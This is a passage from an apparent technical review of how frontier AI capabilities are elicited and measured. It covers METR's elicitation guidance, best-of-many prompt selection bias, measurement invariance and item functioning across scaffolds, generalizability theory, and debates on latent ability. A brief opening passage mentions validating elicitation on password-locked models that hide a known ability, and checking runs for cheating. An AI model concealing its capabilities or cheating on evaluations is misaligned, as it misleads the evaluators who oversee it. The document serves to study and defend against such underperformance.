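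Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR recommends that another team check this by trying to improve it, and that evaluators also test their procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they know. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

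### The best of 20 prompts

Keeping the test tasks separate matters because the best method on a set of tasks is partly the luckiest. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each of them. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the 20 results are independent, the highest will be about 1.87 standard errors above the truth on average:

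50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%

There is a 44% chance that at least one prompt scores 60% or more. With 200 prompts, the expected best score rises to about 64%. With 20 prompts and 1,000 questions, it is about 53%.

In practice, scores under different prompts won't be independent, because the same model answers the same questions each time. If their correlation is 0.75, the expected excess is halved, from 9.3 points to 4.7, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

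The evaluator can remove the excess by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. In this example, the winning prompt would score about 50% on new questions. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the elicitation works only on the tasks used to develop it.

The separate score is a fair estimate for the chosen method, but it may be lower than C(E) because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong method. If one prompt's true accuracy is 60% and another's is 55%, the worse prompt will score higher on 50 development questions about 30% of the time.

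The best score on a single set of tasks is more useful for showing that a model cannot do something than for showing that it can. If the highest-scoring of 20 prompts still falls well short of the threshold, even though its score may be due partly to luck, the evaluator has good evidence that none of the 20 would reach it.

### Elicitation in METR's time-horizon work

METR reports models' time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards it checks for cheating and whether the model had enough tokens.

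METR (2026) found that neither of two commercial coding agents was clearly better than METR's own scaffolds, which readers sometimes suspect are too simple. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

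Adding these two products to E therefore doesn't seem to raise the maximum much. But METR ran them in an automated test, though they are designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. METR thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve both products. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be much better at using Codex.

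The uncertainty in a time horizon is large even with the scaffold fixed. METR's estimated 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval comes from resampling the data, so it doesn't account for the possibility that an untried scaffold would do better. METR's original time-horizon paper was followed in January 2026 by a note on its limitations, written by one of the main authors. The note discusses the choice of tasks and the human baselines at length but does not list weak elicitation.

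An outside evaluator cannot know whether the developer has a better elicitation method. For its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the capabilities it expected. This is reasonable, since OpenAI knows what its engineers have tried, but it means the conclusion that the model poses little risk depends partly on those statements being accurate.

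Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a model already solves nearly every task, better elicitation has little room to raise its score, so comparing scaffolds would reveal little. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

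### What published papers report

Most researchers who test language models don't follow anything like METR's procedure, and readers can rarely tell how hard they tried to elicit a model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers, published mostly between 2022 and early 2026, that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could obtain readable full text for only 4,766. A language model extracted the details and people checked only samples of its work, so the percentages contain some error.

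In the full texts, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy. Among papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Among those that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model, although the rate rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

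These figures cover the final configuration, not the work that went into choosing it. A paper could report its prompt in full without saying whether it was the first one the researchers wrote or the best of 50. If two models both have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tries one prompt on the first and keeps the best score from 20 on the second, the second may appear to lead by 9 points. Uneven effort also skews the comparison when a company spends months tuning its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. Testing both on new tasks doesn't fix this, because the better-tuned model really will perform better.

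Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. When the result is negative, such a conclusion goes far beyond what was tested. "AI cannot diagnose this condition" is true only if every available model fails under every method of elicitation, and a typical paper has tested a few models in one or two ways.

The models are often old as well. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

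They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used models further behind the best available than papers with positive ones, but found no support for this. The estimated difference was −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). Weaker models therefore don't seem to explain why some papers report failure and others success. Weaker elicitation might, but the audit did not test that.

### When the score measures the engineers

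More elicitation isn't always better, because the people doing it may put their own knowledge into the prompt or scaffold. In one of Qian and colleagues' runs, a program answered every question without any contribution from the model.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, even if the prompts differ. They know that this invites contrived conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat, and they rely on the requirement that the model be trying to do the task to exclude them. The requirement excludes that prompt, but it allows one that contains a specialist's complete procedure for diagnosing a disease. If the model follows the procedure correctly, its answers change when the symptoms change and stay the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the test for trying. Someone could fairly claim that the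 model can follow a diagnostic procedure, but not that it already knew how to diagnose the disease.

METR's guidelines offer a more useful rule for such cases. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would help on tasks in general, such as today's date or how its tools work, METR counts the failure as spurious, and the evaluator may put the fact in the prompt. If the model lacks a hint that is needed only for a particular task, METR counts the failure as real. Under this rule, E can include a prompt that any competent user might write for any task, but not the specialist's procedure.

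The rule is too strict for some claims. A hospital that buys a diagnostic product gets the specialists' procedure with it, and a well-funded attacker may employ specialists too. In both cases, E should include as much of the specialists' work as the supplier or attacker could afford. A claim about what an ordinary doctor could get from the model after an hour's practice needs a much smaller E.

If two teams elicited the same model separately, with the same time and development tasks, their results would show how much the score depends on who does the elicitation. If one team reaches 80% on new tasks and the other 55%, the 80% is still good evidence that the model can do the tasks with the first team's method, provided the method doesn't contain the answers. But the 25-point difference comes from the teams, so comparing this model with another would require several teams to work on both.

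## Measurement invariance across prompts, scaffolds and budgets

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Claude Code may have made the agent somewhat better at every kind of task, or much better at one kind and no better at the rest. A general improvement should carry over to new tasks, but an improvement on one kind of task may not. Evaluators need to know how the score changed on each item to tell which happened.

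### What invariance requires

The usual definition of measurement invariance comes from the psychometricians Gideon Mellenbergh (1989) and William Meredith (1993):

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the response to an item, θ is latent ability and g is the condition, such as a prompt, a scaffold or an inference budget. The equation means that once you know the examinee's ability, also knowing the condition doesn't help you predict the response.

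An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish DIF from a difference in ability. If a model answers more questions correctly with a larger budget, the budget may simply have raised θ. An item shows DIF only if performance on it improved by more or less than the rise in θ predicts. Wallin and Huang call DIF uniform if this difference, measured on the θ scale, is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if it depends on ability.

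Invariance comes in levels, which psychologists usually define with a linear model of the score on item j:

X_j = ν_j + λ_j·θ + error

The loading λ_j is how steeply the score rises with ability θ, and the intercept ν_j is the expected score when θ = 0. For right-or-wrong items, the loading corresponds to discrimination (how sharply an item separates strong from weak examinees), and the intercept corresponds to difficulty.

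| Level | What has to match across conditions | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which ability | The benchmark measures the same kind of ability in both scaffolds |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The gap between two models is wider in one scaffold than in the other |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | An agent has more of the ability in one scaffold than in the other |

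Most claims about scaffolds and budgets are about levels of ability, so they need scalar invariance. Scaffolds can also break metric invariance. In one run by Qian and colleagues, a program answered every question, so a stronger model would have scored no higher and the loadings fell to zero.

### Three items and two scaffolds

Suppose a test has three items with difficulties β of −1, 0 and 1, and a model with ability θ = 0 takes it in a plain loop. The Rasch model sets the logit of the success probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to θ − β. The logits are therefore 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to success rates of 73%, 50% and 27%.

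A general scaffold adds 1 to the logit of every item, perhaps by having the model check its work. A narrow scaffold adds 3 to the logit of the hardest item and nothing to the others, perhaps because its developers wrote a routine for that kind of problem.

| Item | Difficulty | Plain loop | General scaffold | Narrow scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
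| Hard | 1 | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| Mean | | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Both scaffolds raise the mean from 50% to 70%. With the general scaffold, the items keep their relative difficulty, so a single change in θ, from 0 to 1, accounts for all three results. The same change should raise the success rate on a new item with a difficulty of 2 from 12% to 27%.

No single value of θ fits the results with the narrow scaffold, because the hard item has become the easiest. Anyone who estimated θ from the 70% would again predict 27% on the new item, but the true rate is still 12% if the routine doesn't apply to it.

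### Equal scores and stable rankings

Equal scores don't show that a test is invariant. If a scaffold adds 2 to the logit of the hard item and subtracts 2 from that of the easy one, the success rates become 27%, 50% and 73%. The mean is still 50%, although the success rates on two of the three items have changed substantially. Hardy and colleagues found signs of this in real leaderboards, where changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score.

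Stable rankings do not establish measurement invariance either. A model with θ = 1 scores 70% on the three items in the plain loop and 85% in the narrow scaffold, while a weaker model with θ = 0 scores 50% and 70%. The stronger model stays ahead in both conditions, even though the hard item shows strong DIF.

Rankings can also change when invariance holds. If a scaffold or a larger budget raises one model's θ by 2 and leaves another's unchanged, the two models may swap ranks while the items' relative difficulties stay the same. Budget curves can therefore cross without violating invariance.

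### Why the test needs anchor items

The general scaffold's results fit a rise of 1 in the model's ability and a drop of 1 in every item's difficulty equally well, because the Rasch model depends only on the difference θ − β. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by using an anchor item, whose difficulty is assumed to be the same in both conditions. If the medium item is an anchor, the rise in its success rate from 50% to 73% must come from ability, so θ rose by 1.

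A bad anchor produces a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. In the narrow scaffold, if the medium item is the anchor, ability appears unchanged and the hard item appears to have become easier by 3. If the hard item is the anchor, ability appears to have risen by 3 and the other two items appear to have become harder by 3. Both accounts predict the same success rates. Both also imply that the hard item became 3 units easier relative to the medium one, because comparisons between items don't depend on the anchor.

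The safest way to choose anchors is by their content. If a scaffold adds a web browser, arithmetic problems that nobody would look up are reasonable candidates. Wallin and Huang also describe statistical methods for when nobody knows which items are safe. One method for the Rasch model takes the median change across items as the change in ability. In the narrow scaffold the changes are 0, 0 and 3, so the median is 0, which is correct. But the method assumes that the typical item shows no DIF. If a scaffold contains special routines for most of the tasks, the method counts their effect as a change in ability.

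When a claim is about a model's weights, an evaluator can hold θ fixed by definition, because the same weights took the test in both conditions, and count every change in score as a change in difficulty. Human testing rarely offers this option. θ has to be free to change if the claim is about the whole agent.

### How to test for it

An invariance test begins with crossed runs, in which every model attempts every item several times in every condition. The evaluator needs the result for each item, which many leaderboards don't publish. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only a benchmark's total score to publishing an exam average without the answers behind it, and have started a repository of item-level results called OpenEval. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asks benchmark operators for a single file with one row for each pair of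 agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date.

Next, the evaluator chooses the anchors, ideally before seeing the results. A common alternative is to start with all the items, drop those that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set may not be invariant. They also point out that confidence intervals are usually wrong if they don't account for choosing the anchors from the same data. Choosing anchors on half of the models and testing on the other half avoids the second problem.

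The evaluator can then test each remaining item with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares examinees with similar scores on the anchors. Suppose 100 models take a test in scaffold A and another 100 take it in scaffold B. These are the numbers that solve one particular item:

| Score on the anchors | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| High | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

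Among low scorers, the odds of success are 10/40 in A and 17/33 in B, which is about 2.1 times as high. The ratio is also about 2.1 among high scorers, so the DIF looks uniform. The method combines the two groups into one odds ratio, here 2.09, where 1 would mean no DIF.

A likelihood-ratio test uses a full model of the responses instead. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial, describes fitting one version in which the item has the same parameters in both conditions, with likelihood L_c, and one in which they may differ, with likelihood L_v. The test statistic is

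G² = 2·ln(L_v / L_c)

and a large value is evidence of DIF. Different methods can disagree about the same item, as *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes, and testers can usually keep an item whose DIF is negligible.

For this reason, the evaluator should report the size of each effect as well as its significance. An odds ratio of 2.09, or 0.74 logits, is large by the usual standards of educational testing. But scaffold B raised the item's success rate from 40% to 55%, and a change of that size in one item would move the total score on a 500-item benchmark by only 0.03 percentage points. DIF affects the total much more when many items shift in the same direction.

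### Obstacles with language models

The odds ratio of 2.09 is only just significant (p ≈ 0.03), even with 100 models per scaffold. Testing 500 items this way would produce about 15 results as strong by chance. Most agent studies have far fewer models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, with 15 tasks per combination. None of the differences was significant, and random variation between runs was about as large as the differences. A study this small can't show whether invariance holds.

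Many models on a leaderboard are also closely related. Dozens may be fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, and these tend to fail on the same items. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied DIF between model families such as Qwen and Llama. They included at most five models per family from each uploader. They chose items on one half of the data and tested on the other, keeping all of an uploader's models in the same half.

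Running the same weights many times doesn't add test takers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models each question 30 times. The main analysis used 15 of those runs and counted each as a fifteenth of a model, so the effective sample was still 25.

Repeated runs can, however, support an invariance test for one model, and the result applies only to that model. With enough attempts at each item in both scaffolds, an evaluator can measure how much the model's log-odds of success changed on each item and check whether the change is the same for all items. For an item with a success rate near 50% and n independent runs per scaffold, the standard error of the change is about √(8/n) logits. Five runs per scaffold give a standard error of 1.26, too large to distinguish a gain of 1 from a gain of 0 or 2, while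 100 runs give 0.28.

Ceiling effects can make a uniform gain in ability look like differential item functioning (DIF), because the same gain in logits adds fewer percentage points to an item that models already solve nearly every time. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) examines METR's data on tasks of different lengths. After September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the yearly gain in success rate rose from 6 to 37 percentage points on tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes, and fell from 10 points to almost none on tasks of under a minute. A single rising θ predicts similar gains, 38.8 points a year on the longer tasks and 2.0 on the shortest, so these changes don't show that newer models improved specifically at longer tasks. It underpredicts the gain only on tasks of more than four hours, where it predicts 12.9 points a year and the actual gain was 21.

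Even that remaining gap may be due to the scaffolds rather than the models, because newer models usually run in newer scaffolds. Meng and colleagues looked for a scaffold that METR had used both before and after September 2024, but found only one newer model with results on the longest tasks.

### Formal tests so far

Very few studies have formally tested whether benchmark scores are invariant across prompts, scaffolds or budgets. In 2025, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* observed that research on language models had largely ignored the assumption that items relate to ability in the same way for every model. The closest studies since have tested invariance across translations, model families and model generations.

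Translating a benchmark is most like changing the prompt, because the same models take both versions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 open models two benchmarks in several languages. They used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Of the other items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% showed significant differential item functioning relative to English. On Global MMLU, which covers many subjects, the average was 31.8%, and the highest rate was 69%, for Swahili.

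These shares leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues selected for their stability. If none of the anchors has DIF, the share for all of MGSM is about 36%, which is still high for problems whose mathematics doesn't change in translation. The shifts were also large, averaging 1.14 logits on MGSM. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in Swahili or Telugu.

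Zheng and Yang tested how DIF between model families affects rankings. They took results from thousands of open models on five benchmarks and re-ranked the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF. The rankings stayed very similar overall, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% when the models were re-ranked on random halves of similar difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, removing the items with the most DIF made no more difference than removing items at random. The results are a reason to distrust narrow leads between families, but they don't show that benchmarks favour Qwen or Llama, since no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

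Meng and colleagues looked across model generations for the same pattern as with the narrow scaffold, a gain on hard items that ability doesn't explain. They used LiveCodeBench, in which models write code directly from a problem statement, so no scaffold could have caused the gain. They estimated the ability of 66 models from 705 easy and medium problems, which served as anchors, and used those estimates to predict performance on 350 hard problems. Models released since September 2024 did about 0.40 logits better on the hard problems than predicted, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

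That estimate assumes that hard problems separate strong from weak models as sharply as easier ones do. If hard problems separate them about 22% more sharply, the effect disappears, although the data suggest that they do so less sharply than easier ones. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

None of these three studies compared scaffolds or budgets. The nearest evidence on scaffolds comes from Hardy and colleagues, who estimated how much the relative difficulty of tasks changes with the scaffold and with the model. Any change with the scaffold is a failure of scalar invariance. They estimated an 84% probability that relative difficulty changes more with the scaffold than with the model. This is suggestive, but each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Nobody appears to have published even this much evidence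 on inference budgets.

### Rankings that survive a new scaffold

Ndzomga's study is often relevant here because it covers 33 scaffolds, although its main aim was to make agent benchmarks cheaper. The method runs a new agent on selected tasks and uses a regression to predict the agent's score on the full benchmark. To test the method on an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga set aside every agent that used that scaffold, selected tasks and fitted the regression using the remaining agents, then predicted the scores of those set aside.

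| What Ndzomga set aside | Rank correlation (ρ) | Variance in scores explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random 20% of agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These are averages over seven or eight benchmarks, using the task-selection method that worked best on each. With a new scaffold, predictions of the actual scores became much worse, but predictions of the agents' order remained nearly as accurate. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

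Ndzomga suggests that a new scaffold changes the relationship between an agent's score x on the selected tasks and its full score y roughly as follows:

y ≈ a·x + b + error

If a is positive and the errors are small, the order stays the same for any values of a and b. Predicting the actual scores requires the correct values of both.

This explanation is plausible, but R² was even lower when Ndzomga set aside a random 20% of agents, which had no particular scaffold in common. At least part of the drop probably comes from training on fewer agents and testing on small groups.

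The rankings also compare agents, each a model in a particular scaffold. Ndzomga predicted an agent's position from its own results on some of the tasks. A high correlation therefore shows that those tasks can stand in for the full benchmark, even with an unfamiliar scaffold. It doesn't show that Claude and GPT would keep their order if both moved to another scaffold, and sometimes their order does change.

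### From human tests to language models

Configural invariance, the most basic level of measurement invariance, often fails between people and language models. Contreras reviews studies that gave models personality questionnaires written for people. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. The human model of personality fitted the answers poorly, even when they were highly consistent with one another. Without configural invariance, there is no basis for saying that a model is more extraverted than the average person. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, makes this objection formally, using Meredith's definition of measurement invariance.

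Questions written for models can have the same problem when their format changes. Contreras wrote questions about 12 tendencies, such as refusing too often, both as statements to agree with and as scenarios with four options. The 25 models ranked in unrelated orders on the two formats, with an average correlation of −0.067. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so some of the disagreement may be measurement error, but there is little evidence that the formats measure the same thing.

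### Generalizability theory

If a claim is about average performance across scaffolds, the evaluator may not need a score to mean the same thing in every scaffold. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for such claims in the 1960s and 1970s. It treats the conditions of a test as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in scores. The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, such as the model. Tasks and scaffolds are then *facets*, the conditions over which the claim should generalise.

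The limit on reliability with unlimited tasks comes from a fuller formula, which Hardy and colleagues use for ranking models with t tasks and s scaffolds:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/t + V_model×scaffold/s + V_rest/(t·s))

Besides V_model, the terms are the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, the variance from their doing so with particular scaffolds, and the residual variance. Suppose V_model is 1 and the other three are 2, 0.5 and 3, in that order. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is about 0.76. Using five times as many tasks would raise it only to 0.79, while using five times as many scaffolds, which requires the same number of runs, would raise it to 0.91.

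If a scaffold helps every model equally, it doesn't affect the ranking, so the formula omits its average effect. It does affect the scores, so for a claim about actual scores, the denominator also needs V_scaffold/s and similar terms for tasks. If V_scaffold is 1 in the example with two scaffolds, reliability falls from 0.76 to 0.55 before counting differences in task difficulty. Hardy and colleagues found that actual scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which fits the pattern in Ndzomga's results.

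They also estimate how similarly the same models would rank on the same tasks under two randomly chosen scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) because that benchmark had only two scaffolds.

The same calculations can help plan an evaluation. Hardy and colleagues project that, for claims about agent tasks in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's unusual strength on any one benchmark would count for less.

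Generalizability theory works best when the tested conditions resemble a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. Tested scaffolds seldom do, since developers often build them for the benchmark. An average over scaffolds may also be the wrong quantity. A company that has settled on Claude Code needs to know how models perform there. If it wants to use results from another scaffold, it has to check whether the items function the same way in both.

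## Whether one stable ability lies behind the scores

Evaluators estimate θ from a model's answers, and it is tempting to treat the result as something the model simply has, as a person has a height. The elicitation results suggest an argument against this:

1. A latent ability belongs to the examinee and explains its answers in every condition.
2. Elicitation can change a model's answers greatly while its weights stay the same.
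3. So the ability that a test measures is not a property of the weights alone.

### Checking the argument

There is good evidence that elicitation changes a model's answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in one of Starace's scaffolds than in another. But not every large change in score is evidence of this, because fine-tuning alters the weights, a scaffold's code may produce the answer instead of the model, and a score may rise only because the evaluator extracts the answers differently.

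Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a score that collapsed for a reason unrelated to reasoning. They trained a model further, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47%, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the extra training had not taught it to produce the marker that ends a text. When they restored that part of the training and used the same data, the score was 66.44, higher than before the extra training. The weights changed in this case, so it isn't an example of the second premise. But the score nearly halved while the ability to find the answers was probably intact. They write a score as

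s = M(D, π, δ, ρ, f) + ε

where D is the set of questions, π the prompt, δ the decoding settings, ρ the rule for extracting and scoring answers, f the model and ε noise. M is the procedure that turns all of this into one number.

The premise that a latent ability explains answers in every condition is stronger than the Rasch model requires. The model describes one test under one set of conditions and has no term for a prompt or scaffold. An evaluator can therefore use its ability parameter, θ, within one scaffold without assuming that θ stays the same in another.

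The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the tasks stay equally hard when the condition changes. If w stands for the weights, c for the condition and j for the item, there are two simple possibilities:

logit P = θ(w) − βⱼ(c)

logit P = θ(w, c) − βⱼ

In the upper formula, ability belongs to the weights, and the condition changes each item's difficulty by the same amount for every model. In the lower one, items keep their difficulty, and ability belongs to the weights and condition together. The argument's conclusion follows only if the upper formula is wrong, although both may be wrong. The upper formula is wrong if the models' ranking changes between conditions by more than chance would explain, as the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra apparently did between OpenHands and PI. The lower formula is wrong if the relative difficulty of the items changes with the condition, which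 tests of measurement invariance check for.

Each set of weights still has a stable profile of success rates across conditions, because fixing the weights, prompt, scaffold and budget also fixes the chance of success on each item. It is unclear whether one number can represent that profile.

### Whether θ is a real thing

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) ask what psychologists commit themselves to when they use a latent variable. A realist thinks θ estimates something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist thinks people construct the latent variable to make sense of their observations. An operationalist equates it with a summary of the scores, such as a weighted total, and an instrumentalist uses it as a tool for prediction.

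They argue that test theory makes sense only on a realist reading. If a test puts John above Jane, the theory gives the probability that this order is mistaken, and it can be mistaken only if John and Jane have true positions. An operationalist also has to assume a separate ability for every test, and so can't say that a test with items a and b measures the same thing as one with items b and c. They concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural reading, and that a constructivist might still find another. AI evaluators speak as realists when they say that a score understates a model's ability, because they are treating the ability as something separate from the score.

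But a good fit does not show that the ability is real. If people toss coins and a tester records heads as correct answers, the results fit the Rasch model perfectly. Everyone has the same chance of heads on every coin, so the model fits with all abilities equal and all difficulties equal, although nobody has a talent for tossing heads. Borsboom and colleagues also point out that five continuous personality traits and six distinct types of person can produce the same averages and correlations.

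### Differences between test takers and changes within one

A variable can explain why test takers differ without describing a process inside any of them. Borsboom and colleagues discuss the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. The data behind this claim compare Einstein with other people, so they support the claim that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower. They don't include observations of Einstein himself with less intelligence.

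Height is different because the same dimension describes both differences between people and changes in one person. Einstein could reach a higher shelf in platform shoes, and so could a taller person in his place. Psychologists would have to show separately that intelligence works this way, because a model that fits a population may not fit most of its members individually.

If people at the same ability level answer an item correctly 70% of the time, each of them may have a 70% chance, or 70% of them may always get it right and the rest never. Testers can't find out which, because they would have to wipe people's memories between attempts. Evaluators can repeat an item with a language model, because each new run starts without memory of the last. Running each model ten times would show whether models with equal ability (θ) have equal chances on an item, but not how one model's chances change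 when its scaffold changes.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, adds that a person's position on a latent variable is only relative to other people. On a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, John's score of 1 means that 84% of people are below him. His score would fall to 0 if everyone else improved enough, even if he stayed the same. Borsboom defends this reading as consistent but finds it unsatisfying, because it makes little sense of research on, say, how antidepressants affect depression. The claim that better elicitation raises a model's ability has the same problem, because differences between models can't establish a change within one model.

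### One scale for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a method that Epoch AI also applies in its capability index. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Their formula is the Rasch model with an added slope for each benchmark:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise with capability. Setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, OpenAI's o3 at high effort 2.51 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65.

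This single number predicts much of the variation in benchmark scores, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of the errors have a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

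Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index's results, even though the questions would be the same. This also fits poorly with a realist reading of the index. In this respect C_m resembles socioeconomic status, which Borsboom and colleagues use as an example of a variable that summarises its indicators (income, education and neighbourhood) rather than causing them.

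The scale mixes different kinds of examinee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears with 64,000 thinking tokens and Claude Opus 4 with 16,000. On benchmarks that Epoch AI did not run itself, scaffolds generally differed between models. Ho and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on prompt, scaffold and computation.

A good fit across models says little about whether a model's ability is stable across configurations. Take three invented models, tested in two scaffolds on an easy item (β = 0) and a hard one (β = 1):

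| Model | Scaffold 1, easy | Scaffold 1, hard | Scaffold 2, easy | Scaffold 2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | 88% | 73% |
| B | 73% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| C | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The Rasch model fits each scaffold's results perfectly. The abilities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 in scaffold 1, and 2, 1 and 0 in scaffold 2. An evaluator who saw only one scaffold's results would find a single dimension and no sign that the ranking reverses in the other scaffold.

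Data from many scaffolds can hide instability too, because models differ so much. GPT-5 is 1.25 units above Claude 2.0 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If changing scaffolds moved models up or down by 0.2 units, the overall fit would be only slightly worse. But the top ten models are all within about 0.2 units of each other, so their order could change completely.

### Model size as a common cause

A single dimension may fit the scores well simply because larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables behind many scores, found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation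 the factors explained. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (R² = 0.47).

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each latent ability, L is how much each task depends on each ability, and E is error. B′ is the table of scores, transformed so that scores can follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises instead of the straight line assumed in the ordinary analysis.

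The new statistical model had two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third that accounted for 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version that kept the S-shaped curve and left out size found almost the same factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably split the dominant factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation was still 0.48. Size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but AI models of the same size also differ in how well they do across tasks.

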